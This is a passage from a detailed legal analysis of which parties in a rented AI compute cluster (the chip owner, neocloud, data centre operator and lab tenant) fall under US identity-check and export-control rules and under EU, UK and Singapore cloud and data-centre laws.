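The proposal would separately have required a provider to report, within 15 days, any transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty would have applied only if the provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction, which included awareness that one was highly probable. Commerce left the technical conditions for such a model to later rules, so the proposal contained no threshold like the 10²⁶ operations in other AI rules.

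For the sample cluster, nearly everything depends on who T is:

| T | Identity checks | Training reports |
|---|---|---|
| US company, all beneficial owners US persons | N confirms this, and the account is then exempt | None |
| US company with a foreign beneficial owner | N verifies that owner | Unclear |
| Foreign company | N verifies T and its foreign beneficial owners | N reports if the model could meet Commerce's conditions |

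A typical US frontier lab would probably be in the first row. Anyone located in the United States counts as a US person, so a foreign founder who lives in San Francisco would not change the result. N would still need a written program and an annual certificate, but Commerce would learn nothing about T's training runs, however large. This is because the rule's legal basis, Executive Order 13984, rests on emergency powers against cyber threats that come largely from abroad, and Commerce was not trying to supervise American AI labs.

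The second row is uncertain because the reporting duty applies to transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". A lab organised under US law is not a foreign person, but the proposed report includes a field for a customer's foreign beneficial owner, which suggests that Commerce wanted to cover at least some US customers with foreign owners. A foreign lab that rented the cluster through a Delaware subsidiary would raise the same question. If the subsidiary trained models for its parent, "on behalf of" should cover the transaction, provided that N knew about the arrangement.

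If T were a foreign lab, N would have trouble completing the report. N would have to estimate the number of operations in the run, give the start and end dates, and name the model of chip. N knows the chips, and could estimate the rest from its network records or ask T. But the report also covers T's policies for protecting its model weights and any thefts or leaks of weights or source code in the past four years, which only T would know reliably.

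The reporting duty would also be hard to apply to long contracts. It begins with a *transaction*, and N and T have one transaction that lasts five years, during which T could complete dozens of runs above 10²⁶ operations. N would know when it signed that a frontier lab was likely to train large models, so it would have to report almost at once, possibly before T had planned any particular run. The form, however, requires the dates and size of a single run. Commerce provided for corrections, follow-up questions and changes in a transaction's terms, but did not say clearly whether a provider must file a new report for every model trained by a customer with standing access to a cluster.

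### Objections to the breadth of the definition

Commerce asked for comments in 2021, before drafting the rule, and received 21. Some commenters wanted Commerce to interpret "provider" as broadly as possible, to catch more foreign hackers. Others wanted it to exempt companies that sell only finished software or platforms for building software.

Commerce called the definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) "expansive". It read the definition as covering proxy services, content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into a numerical one. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, advised clients that the definition was "intentionally expansive". In announcing the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the definition was consistent with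 how industry and the public understand IaaS.

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the proposal. It expected the proposal to harm a wide range of internet companies, users who value data privacy and, ultimately, national security. Some of Commerce's own examples seem to stretch the definition. The definition seems to require that the customer can run an operating system of its choice on the service, and it is hard to see how the customer of a domain name resolution service does that. Commerce was also very unsure how many companies it would regulate. Its estimate ran from 25, a core group of IaaS providers, to 1,837, which also counts every telecommunications reseller in the country.

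Other critics doubted that the rule would work. The technology think tank ITIF shared the government's aim but said in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective. Several people had told Commerce in 2021 that capable hackers would get round identity checks and that foreign customers might move to foreign providers.

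As concessions to the 2021 comments, Commerce dropped the collection of national identification numbers, which Trump's order had listed, let providers design their own checks, and proposed to exempt providers with good programs for deterring abuse. It has not published a reply to the 2024 comments, which agencies normally do when they issue a final rule.

Little of this dispute affects N. Even if Commerce dropped content delivery networks and domain name resolution from the definition, N would still be renting out bare-metal servers, which the order gives as an example.

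### Where the rule stands

The proposed rule appears to be dormant. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a public tracker of technology regulation, lists the proposal's status as "processing consultation" and its last event as the close of comments on April 29, 2024. It lists neither a final rule nor a withdrawal. Commerce has not announced that it has abandoned the proposal, so its dormancy is an inference from the lack of recorded activity. The proposal currently binds nobody, so N has no duty under it to find out who T is.

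The legal authority for the identity checks is still in force. In March 2026 President Trump renewed the national emergency on which Executive Order 13984 depends, and his notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists that order among the measures taken to address the emergency. Commerce could therefore still finish this part of the rule, though it might well ask for comments again after so long.

The training reports have a weaker legal basis. Commerce proposed them, along with the requirement that foreign resellers check their own customers, because President Biden directed it to in Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind both parts of the proposal but did not formally withdraw the proposal itself.

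Commerce might try to base the training reports on Executive Order 13984 alone, which lets it make whatever rules are necessary to identify foreign customers, keep records about them and restrict the dangerous ones. Asking a provider how many operations were used to train a customer's model goes well beyond those purposes, so Commerce would probably want a new order or a statute first.

Commerce has since turned to export controls to regulate foreign use of American chips. In November 2026 it issued an interim rule that took effect immediately, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires export licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies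 headquartered in China and certain other countries.

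## Whom do European, British and Singaporean infrastructure laws hold responsible?

The US proposal would have covered N because its definition of the service expressly includes dedicated servers. European, British and Singaporean laws define cloud computing as a pool of "shareable" resources, which is an awkward fit for 50,000 chips that only one lab may use. But these laws also regulate data centres, which the US proposal left out, so they can apply to the building that houses the sample cluster even if N is not a cloud provider.

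Commerce wanted to know who was renting American servers, whereas European, British and Singaporean lawmakers mainly want services to keep running, hackers to stay out and data centres to waste less energy. Their laws put the duties on suppliers and mostly ignore the customer. D can do much of what these laws require, but only N can patch and repair the servers, so it matters a good deal whether N is covered as well.

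### The word "shareable" in NIS2

The European Union's main cybersecurity law is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which member states apply through their own legislation. Companies in certain sectors, including digital infrastructure, must manage the risks to their networks and systems and report serious incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Digital infrastructure companies must deal with physical security as well as hacking.

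NIS2 treats cloud computing services and data centre services as separate categories. A cloud computing service gives its users remote access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", which they can administer on demand. The service's provider bears the legal duties, and on the sample cluster that provider could only be N.

The recitals, the introductory paragraphs before an EU law's articles, explain most of these terms. Resources are shareable if they "are provided to multiple users who share a common access to the service", with separate processing for each user on the same equipment. Elasticity and on-demand administration mean much the same as rapid scaling and self-service in the NIST definition.

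N can argue that it does none of this, since it has one customer with a fixed number of chips.

On the first point, there is a good argument that having only one customer does not take a service outside NIS2's definition of cloud computing. The recitals list private clouds, which serve a single organisation, among the types of cloud that NIS2 covers. The "multiple users" could then be T's own researchers.

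Exclusive use alone therefore probably doesn't exclude N. Bare metal gives N a better argument, because T's scheduler provides the elasticity, not anything N supplies. A neocloud that runs the scheduler itself, as CoreWeave does in its standard service, would find it much harder to deny that it provides a cloud. Recitals help interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, so national regulators and courts have some room to decide either way.

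### The data centre as a fallback

According to its recitals, the EU's NIS2 Directive should cover providers of data centre services even when those services are not cloud services. A data centre service supplies buildings for the "centralised accommodation, interconnection and operation" of IT equipment, along with its power and cooling.

D clearly provides such a service to N. N may also provide one to T, since T has contracted with N for working servers in a powered and cooled building, and the definition doesn't require the provider to own the building. N could reply that D supplies the power and cooling. If a regulator rejected that argument, both companies would have duties for the same site, because NIS2 has no rule for choosing between two providers in a chain.

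The recitals exclude a company's in-house site if it is "owned and operated by the entity concerned, for its own purposes". T meets only the last condition, so its sole use of the machines does not change D's position. If T bought the building and ran it with its own staff, the site would no longer fall in this category, even if the chips did the same computing. T might still have duties under NIS2 for the online services it sells, since the cloud category includes finished software.

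NIS2 might also cover N as a managed service provider, meaning a company that installs, runs or maintains other companies' IT systems, either on the customer's premises or remotely. N does this kind of work, but on machines that its own subsidiary owns, in a building that N itself leases. The description would fit Fluidstack better at River Bend if Anthropic leases the chips directly from another company and Fluidstack operates them on Anthropic's behalf.

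Whether N counts as a cloud, data centre or managed service provider has little effect on the maximum fine. For the larger companies in these categories, member states must set that maximum at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The category does affect which systems the provider has to secure. If the law covers only D, a regulator can inspect the doors, generators and cooling controls, but no company is obviously responsible for the firmware on the servers.

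### Energy reports and the Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, instead names the "owners and operators" of data centres. Member states must require them to publish information every year if the installed IT equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts, and the sample cluster draws 180 times as much.

D both owns and operates the building, so the duty falls on D. S owns the chips but not the data centre, which EU energy law defines as a structure that houses computer systems. If N took a triple-net lease and ran the power and cooling itself, D would still be the owner but N would be the operator. Under the Commission's 2024 reporting rules, the operator must submit the figures to a European database.

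Whoever runs the building can supply most of the required information: energy and water consumption, reuse of waste heat, temperature settings and the share of renewable power. But the list also includes data traffic and the amount of data stored and processed, which D can't measure. The 2024 rules therefore treat co-location, where customers install and manage their own equipment in someone else's building, as a separate type of data centre. D's building is a co-location data centre because N brings the servers. The reports name the site's owner and operator, but the required list doesn't include a lab that rents from the operator's customer.

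The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, would add few duties for a cluster like this one. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies, three of which control over 70% of the European market. The proposal would support selected data centre projects and create a scheme to recognise cloud services at different levels of "sovereignty" (roughly, their independence from foreign control). Member states would have to assess which level each public-sector use needs.

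D might apply for support as a strategic project, and N might seek recognition to sell to public bodies. Neither step would be necessary to rent 50,000 chips to a private lab. But the proposal would make D's energy performance matter more, because it uses a rating scheme developed under the Energy Efficiency Directive to identify sustainable data centres. The European Commission concedes that the directive by itself gives operators no incentive to improve other than transparency and reputation.

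Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) still described the Act as a proposal in early August. The European Parliament and member states would have to adopt it before it bound anyone. In January 2026, the Commission also proposed targeted amendments to NIS2, mainly to simplify compliance.

### Britain's megawatt thresholds

Britain's existing rules on cloud services date from 2018 and implement the EU's first NIS Directive, the predecessor of NIS2. They also define a cloud computing service by its "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", so N could make much the same argument under British law as under EU law.

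The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would add data centres to these rules. Parliament may have amended or enacted it since. A data centre service essentially means providing a physical structure that houses and connects IT equipment, along with supporting infrastructure such as power and cooling. The provider would have to manage security risks and report significant incidents. The most serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

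The Bill measures a data centre by its rated IT load, the power available to the computing equipment. The threshold is 1 MW for a data centre that serves other companies, and 10 MW for an "enterprise" data centre, which an organisation runs solely for its own IT needs. The sample cluster exceeds both, at about 90 MW.

D would be the duty-holder, since it provides the physical structure. The case for covering N is weaker than under NIS2, because the British definition focuses on the building and its supporting equipment, which N rents from D. N might still be covered as a cloud provider or under a new category for managed service providers, though the same doubts apply as in the EU.

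The British approach to data centres that companies run for their own use makes more sense for AI, because the risk of a thief copying the model weights doesn't depend on who owns the building. A lab that moved from a rented 90 MW building into one it owned and ran itself would leave NIS2's data centre category but remain in the British one.

### Singapore's two licences

Singapore's Parliament passed the *Digital Infrastructure Bill* on October 7, 2026. The bill, as introduced in September, creates two licences, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) administers.

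The first is for providers of "major foundational digital infrastructure", and its purpose is security and resilience. Licensees must protect their services physically and against hackers, plan for interruptions and recovery, and notify IMDA of incidents. There are two ways to need this licence:

- A company provides a data centre facility service in a building with a critical IT load of at least 10 MW. This is the maximum power that the building is designed to supply to IT equipment.
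- A company provides a cloud service that has earned at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, on average over the previous three years. Only rentals of infrastructure or of software platforms count, not finished software.

The second licence covers energy and water efficiency and is for anyone who operates a data centre of 3 MW or more. It applies even if the operator uses the whole building itself, with exceptions for bodies such as government agencies and universities. One company can need both licences for the same building.

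About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres meet the 10 MW or S$100 million thresholds, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The sample cluster would be very large compared with them. Singapore has about 1.6 GW of capacity in total, and in August it awarded only 200 MW of new capacity, split among four operators.

The 10 MW test applies to data centres that serve somebody other than their operator. These include co-location data centres, where the operator hosts other parties' computers. After companies asked for a clearer distinction, the government also added an express reference to cloud data centres, which an operator uses solely to provide cloud services to unrelated customers. The test excludes other buildings that only the operator uses. D's building is a co-location data centre because D hosts N's servers there, and its capacity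 is nine times the 10 MW threshold.

### How N can escape the cloud test

N has three arguments against needing a cloud licence in Singapore. The first rests on Singapore's definition of a cloud service, which also requires a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources".

The second comes from Singapore's definition of infrastructure as a service, which requires that the customer "does not manage or control the underlying physical and virtual resources". The US definition refers only to "most of the underlying hardware", which T leaves to N. Because Singapore's definition also mentions virtual resources, N can argue that it does not cover bare metal, where T creates and controls any virtual machines itself. IMDA could answer that T still does not control the physical servers.

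N's third argument concerns revenue, and it could succeed even if the other two failed. A business counts as a "user in Singapore" only if it is incorporated or registered there. If T is a Delaware company with no registration in Singapore and signs the contract itself, N's revenue from T counts as zero, even though every chip is in Singapore.

If a Singaporean subsidiary of T signs instead, N easily passes the S$100 million threshold. T's take-or-pay contract covers 438 million chip-hours a year (50,000 × 8,760), so N would reach the threshold at about 23 Singapore cents per chip-hour, far below the rental price of such chips. But the three-year average might give a new neocloud some time before it needed a licence. The government has not yet decided how providers should attribute revenue to users in Singapore, according to MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill*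 (2026), the digital ministry's response to comments on the draft.

The revenue test depends on where the customer is, so N could run the cluster in Norway and still need a Singaporean licence if its customer were a Singaporean company and its service counted as a cloud. The data centre test applies only to buildings in Singapore, wherever the customer is.

If this law does not cover N, D's licence will not require D to secure N's servers instead. MDDI intends the security requirements for data centres to cover only what the operator directly controls, which in a co-location building excludes customers' equipment outside that control. This is fair to D, which has no access to N's servers, but it means that nobody would have a duty under this law to secure the 50,000 chips or the software that manages them, which a thief would target to steal T's model weights.

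### Does anyone else depend on the cluster?

D might have its own argument, because the Bill's security licence requires both more than 10 MW and a likelihood that losing the service would disrupt "a large number of businesses or organisations" that rely on it. Tan Kiat How, the minister who spoke for the Bill, told Parliament that many digital services often depend on one data centre or cloud provider, so a single failure can affect them all.

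This concern does not fit a cluster that T uses only for training, because if it failed, T would lose time and money but other businesses might not notice. If T also used it to answer requests from thousands of companies, a failure could disrupt all of them. Whether D needs a licence could therefore depend on how T divides the chips between training and inference, which D can't see from its power meters. IMDA may well treat a 90 MW building as major without considering that division, but the wording gives D a reason to object.

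IMDA can demand information to find out whether a company needs the licence, but the company may withhold anything that a contract obliges it to keep confidential. A frontier lab's contract is likely to contain a confidentiality clause. Once a company holds a licence, it can no longer withhold information on those grounds.

### Choosing one operator

Unlike the European and British laws, Singapore's efficiency licence has a rule for choosing between several possible operators. A person operates a data centre if they control its operating, maintenance or environmental policies. If several people do, the operator is the one with "the greatest authority to introduce and implement" those policies.

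On the sample cluster this is almost certainly D. N decides how to maintain the servers, but D sets the policies for the building, its power and its cooling. If a triple-net lease left all of this to N, N would qualify instead and D would be only a landlord. S could not qualify in either case, because it owns the chips but sets no policies. The test is a form of effective control, since it depends on practical power over the site rather than title.

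If N were the operator, it might also not need the security licence. N would be the only company using the building directly, and renting out bare-metal servers might not count as a cloud service. N could then claim the exclusion for buildings that only their operator uses, even though it had rented every chip to T. IMDA could reply that T, which is unrelated to N, is the real user, and that N also hosts computers belonging to a separate company, S. It would be strange, though, for a security law to apply or not depending on S, which was set up to satisfy lenders.

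The efficiency licence also makes D partly responsible for machines it does not control. IMDA may set efficiency standards for IT equipment "whether installed by a customer of the licensee or otherwise". D would then answer to the regulator for chips that S bought and N runs, and would need a clause in N's lease to enforce the standard. Operators objected that they have little influence over when customers replace their servers, and MDDI agreed not to impose such standards at the outset.

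### Penalties and emergency orders

For most breaches of either licence, IMDA can impose a penalty of up to S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The maximum penalty for failing to follow a written direction is S$100,000. Operating without a licence is a crime, but the maximum fine is also S$100,000, plus S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. A neocloud that is unsure whether it needs a licence may therefore have little financial reason to apply for one, since holding it would expose the company to the larger penalties.

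IMDA can also suspend or revoke a licence. For a less serious breach of the efficiency licence, it can reduce the data centre's permitted IT load. If D broke the efficiency rules, T could lose the use of thousands of chips without having done anything wrong.

In an emergency, the minister can give orders to "any person or organisation", which could include N, S or T whether or not they hold a licence. Anyone who disobeys can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The minister may use this power only against threats to the continuous provision of a major service. The minister could therefore order N to help keep D's building running during a cyberattack, but could not normally halt a training run on the grounds that the model was dangerous.

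None of this applies to a working cluster yet. The Bill takes effect on a date the minister chooses, and Lee reports that the government is still working out the detailed requirements. Companies are expected to need licences by mid-2027, according to Singapore Law Watch.

### The laws side by side

None of these laws imposes a duty on T as the tenant or on S as the chip owner. In the table, "exclusivity" means that only T uses the cluster.

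| Law | Word used | Party reached on the sample cluster | Effect of exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, cloud | Provider of "shareable" resources | Possibly N; more likely if it runs the scheduler | Helps N's case for being outside, but probably not enough alone |
| NIS2, data centre | Provider of a "data centre service" | D, and arguably N | None, unless the user also owns and operates the site |
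| Energy Efficiency Directive | "Owners and operators" | D | None |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposal) | Mainly member states and public buyers | Nobody, unless D or N seeks its benefits | None |
| UK Bill, as introduced | Provider of a data centre service | D | None; own use by the operator raises the threshold from 1 MW to 10 MW |
| Singapore, security licence for data centres | Provider of a "data centre facility service" | D | May leave too few businesses dependent on the site |
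| Singapore, security licence for clouds | Provider of a "regulated cloud computing service" | N only if its service is a cloud and T's contracting company is Singaporean | Helps N's case; a foreign T removes the revenue |
| Singapore, efficiency licence | Person with the "greatest authority" over policies | D, or N if it runs the building | None |

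## Who needs the licence when export-controlled chips are rented out?

Unlike the European, British and Singaporean laws, US export controls cover S, the company that owns the chips, because they apply to the chips themselves and to whoever ships, receives or passes them on. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send an item out of the United States (an *export*), to send it from one foreign country to another (a *reexport*), or to change its end use or end user within one foreign country (an *in-country transfer*), even if nobody moves it.

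None of these happens when S buys chips for a building in Texas and N rents them to T. If the sample cluster were instead in Norway and N were an American company, someone would have exported or reexported 50,000 advanced chips, and BIS could ask who received them. Until recently, BIS rarely asked who used such chips over the internet.

### Why renting out a chip was not an export

In 2008 a company asked BIS whether export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the rules, because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

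Under the opinion, US persons still could not knowingly provide a service that would directly help certain countries with missiles, or anyone with chemical or biological weapons. A provider that sent a foreign user controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would also be exporting those. But ordinary rentals were free of export control. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software, so a foreign customer who uses a program on an American server without downloading it has not received an export of it.

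N could therefore have rented the whole Norwegian cluster to a lab in Beijing without a licence, although shipping the same chips to Beijing would have required one. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes this as the general position until November 2026.

A less noticed part of the 2009 opinion shows that BIS already restricted who could use some exported computers remotely. Companies could export them without an individual licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS waived this condition for clouds only where a user might reach several systems at once and nobody could tell which. That waiver would not cover dedicated capacity such as the sample cluster, where everyone knows which machines T is using.

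The opinion's main conclusion probably covered dedicated clusters too, because it does not depend on customers sharing the chips: N keeps them however many customers it has. But BIS tied its answer to the facts in the request, which described customers running predetermined programs, and T has much more control than that over a bare-metal cluster.

### The chip owner as applicant

In October 2024 BIS allowed data centres abroad to become "validated end users", recipients it has vetted in advance so that suppliers can ship advanced chips to them without a separate licence each time. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened this status to "end users who operate data centers" in countries where the chips would otherwise need a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. D operates the building and N operates the computers in it, so the wording left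 some doubt about which of them should apply.

An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this, and describe its security, its service providers and how much computing each intended use required. The host country's government also had to give assurances. Once approved, the data centre would report to BIS twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them and its customers. T would appear in these reports but would not have to file one.

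BIS could also attach conditions to an approval, such as on-site inspections or a commitment not to supply computing power above a set threshold to companies or countries of concern. BIS could therefore restrict remote use, but only for companies that wanted the status enough to accept the conditions.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was meant to manage the spread of advanced chips worldwide. It divided the data centre authorisation into a universal version, for building in many countries, and a national one. In its published FAQ, BIS said the applicant should be the "party that has ownership of the advanced compute". The applicant would name the other companies involved in operations.

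S owns the sample cluster's chips. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, a notice to exporters, an owner seeking the universal authorisation had to certify that it would follow a set of detailed guidelines. S has no staff to follow them, so it would have had to rely on N and D to do so, or N would have had to apply on behalf of the group.

Ownership also determined whose quota the chips counted against. A universal authorisation holder headquartered in the United States or a close partner country could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group. The regulation, as published by CustomsMobile, counted chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", so S's chips would count as N's. A second cap allowed no more than 7% in any single country outside the group, such as Malaysia. To put the 50,000-chip sample cluster there, N's group would have needed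 to own about 714,000 chips of this kind (50,000 ÷ 0.07).

T rents all its chips, so the caps would have counted it as owning none. It could have rented a cluster of this size in Malaysia from each of four very large providers, giving it 200,000 chips there, without using any quota of its own. A lab that wanted to own 200,000 chips in Malaysia would have needed about 2.9 million in total. The caps limited the four providers, but they did not measure how much computing power one lab had gathered abroad.

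The AI Diffusion Rule also introduced a control on the weights of some advanced models, which was its only control on something T owns. If T copied such weights from the United States to the Norwegian cluster, T would be the exporter, whoever owned the chips.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission also removed the control on model weights.

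### Looking at the recipient's headquarters

BIS had closed one route for Chinese companies in November 2023. Since then, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). That group includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. The requirement applies wherever the company receiving the chips is located, and BIS's regulation gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad.

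The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, said it had not. It also said that, "until further notice", genuine data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

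This test depends only on who receives the chips. A Chinese-headquartered neocloud could not equip a data centre in Norway unless somebody obtained a licence. But N could equip one without a licence and rent it to a Chinese-headquartered lab, because the recipients, S and N, were both American.

A January 2026 rule on sales to China itself took more account of remote users. Its conditions require a qualified independent laboratory to check each shipment, and limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its supplier ships to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The supplier applies for the licence, but the final recipient, or "ultimate consignee", must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. If the recipient were a special-purpose company like S, it would again have nobody to do the screening.

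### What the November 2026 rule controls

On November 19, 2026, BIS extended the headquarters test from the company that receives the chips to the companies that use them remotely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added 15 CFR 744.24 to the export regulations. A party now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The company's access can be direct or indirect. BIS will consider applications case by case.

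The rule treats certain rentals of computing as a use of the chips that requires a licence, not as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule substantially narrows the position BIS took in 2009 but does not, on its face, completely overturn it. Because the licence requirement applies to the use of the chips, the duty falls on the companies that supply, hold or hand them over, even though the remote user's identity triggers it.

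"Significant" means an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. At 40,000 TPP per chip, the threshold equals 300 chips, which would fill just over four racks. The sample cluster has about 2 billion TPP, roughly 167 times the threshold.

This threshold is low compared with those in frontier AI laws. At the rate of use assumed earlier, 300 chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. They could still train smaller models or serve a finished one to many users, and BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them.

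TPP also measures how fast chips can compute, so a threshold based on it ignores how long a customer uses them. A customer with 299 of these chips for five years would stay below the threshold, while one with 301 would be above it from the first day. A customer's total is easy to calculate for dedicated capacity, because the contract gives the number of chips. A shared cloud provider would have to decide how to count a customer whose jobs move between machines and use 50 chips at noon and 500 at midnight.

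According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to the total across "linked data centers", so a company cannot avoid the rule just by spreading chips across linked sites. Linked data centres are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If N gave a Chinese-headquartered customer 100 chips at each of four linked sites, the total would be 16 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest.

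A customer renting bare metal can also link sites itself. A lab might rent 200 chips from N and 200 from another neocloud, then use its own software to run them as one system. Each neocloud would be supplying 8 million TPP and might not know about the other. The description of linked data centres seems to fit this system, but the neoclouds probably would not have the required knowledge unless the lab told them.

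**Knowledge** again includes awareness that something is highly probable, and can include deliberately avoiding the facts. For an initial sale, the test is what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. According to the rule's summary, data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers.

The way neoclouds borrow makes this test easier to apply. N normally has to sign a contract with T before it can borrow to buy the chips, so N already knows they are for T when a supplier ships them to S. The supplier can therefore ask for the tenant's name and expect an answer, whereas the owner of a shared cloud may not know who will be using its machines in six months.

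Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, not on where the customer's office or servers are. It applies if T is a Norwegian subsidiary of a Beijing company, but not if T is a French lab with no Chinese parent, even if some of T's engineers are in Beijing.

The due diligence goes further than the licence requirement, because it covers any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. Suppose Chinese investors own 40% of a Singapore-headquartered lab with no parent company. N would not seem to need a licence to serve the lab under the wording of the headquarters test, but it would still have to look into the investors, and it might find that the Singapore headquarters was little more than an address.

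**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to select products or videos. BIS considers them less dangerous than advanced AI models. This is the only part of the test that depends on what the chips compute, and N would struggle to check it. T could run a recommender system during an inspection and train a language model on the same bare-metal servers the next day. N might notice something suspicious in its network records, but it would mostly have to rely on T's word.

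Some foreign-made goods normally fall outside US export rules if they contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot use this allowance when they have knowledge of a prohibited use, so S could not avoid the rule by buying servers from a foreign manufacturer that had already installed the chips.

### The 90-day deadline

Some data centres were already serving Chinese-headquartered companies when the rule came out, as the 2009 opinion had allowed. To keep providing computing above the threshold, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or by February 17, 2027.

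BIS places this requirement on "any data center", but a data centre isn't a legal person. For the sample cluster, the phrase could mean D, which owns the building, N, which provides the computing, or S, which owns the chips. N is the natural applicant because it has the contract with the customer.

A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That would hurt N, which needs more chips for its next cluster. It might barely affect S, because its owners created it to buy one set of chips and it already has them. A restriction would have to cover the rest of S's corporate group to have much effect.

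The deadline also raises a legal difficulty. If a Chinese-headquartered lab has used the same machines since 2025 and is still using them in February 2027, the chips will not have moved and the user will be the same, so it is not obvious which export, reexport or in-country transfer would need the licence. BIS may be relying on the threat of future restrictions to get companies to apply. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind "significant but contestable".

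### Which company must apply when the use changes?

A cluster may outlast its first tenant. If a data centre abroad later starts providing significant computing to a company headquartered in China, BIS says a licence is needed by "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The wording seems meant to cover everyone involved, but it leaves unclear which of them must get the licence when they are separate companies.

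"Owner" is the most ambiguous word. Next to "operator", it appears to mean D, the owner of the data centre. But D does not own the chips, has no contract with the customer and cannot tell from its meters who is using the chips. If "owner" means the chip owner, it refers to S. "Operator" could mean either D or N.

BIS refers to an "other party making the transfer", so it seems to assume that the owner or operator would also be making one. On this reading, the company that causes the change of use needs the licence, and owning the building does not by itself give D a duty. Morrison Foerster adds that the control applies whether or not the person possessing the chips took part in the original sale, so N cannot avoid it by pointing out that somebody else imported them.

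If T's contract ends and N signs a new one with a Chinese-headquartered lab, the answer is fairly easy. N knows the customer and is making the change, and S effectively knows the same things because N manages it. Either N or S should apply for the licence, and the other should make sure that the application has been made.

Suppose that a Chinese-headquartered company buys T in the third year of the contract. T's engineers keep using the same machines and N has signed nothing new, but the data centre is now serving a company with a Chinese parent. N may learn of the sale from the news, although T knew about it long before it happened. If "making" a transfer requires choosing who receives the computing, N has not made one. BIS could answer that N is still the operator and that continuing to provide the service is enough. A careful neocloud would want a contract that requires the tenant to give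 notice of a change of ownership and lets the neocloud suspend service while it waits for a licence.

The case is harder if H, a large cloud company that rents the whole cluster from N, rents 400 of the chips to a Chinese-headquartered lab. Those chips total 16 million TPP, which is above the threshold. H does not own the chips or run the building, but it is the "other party" because it knows the customer and changes the use. N sees only that H is using the machines it has paid for.

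If N and S honestly don't know about the new user, they probably have no duty to apply for a licence, because the control depends on knowledge. But the definition of knowledge makes it risky for them not to ask. A neocloud that rented out clusters abroad and refused to learn who the final users were could have trouble defending itself. Once N finds out, it can't safely leave the matter to H, because N is still running the machines for the new user.

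| What happens at the Norwegian cluster | Who knows first | Who probably needs the licence |
|---|---|---|
| N signs T, a US lab with no Chinese parent | N and T | Nobody under this rule |
| N signs a Chinese-headquartered lab before buying the chips | N | The chip supplier, once it has knowledge |
| N replaces T with a Chinese-headquartered lab | N | N or S |
| A Chinese-headquartered company buys T | T | Unclear; N is the likeliest |
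| H rents 400 chips to a Chinese-headquartered lab | H | H, and perhaps N once it knows |

The last column does not list the tenant. The tenant could be the "other party" if it passed the machines on to somebody else, but it does not transfer them just by using them. The tenant can still put the cluster out of compliance by changing its parent company, and other companies must then respond to a change they were not consulted about.

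### When the tenant is an American lab

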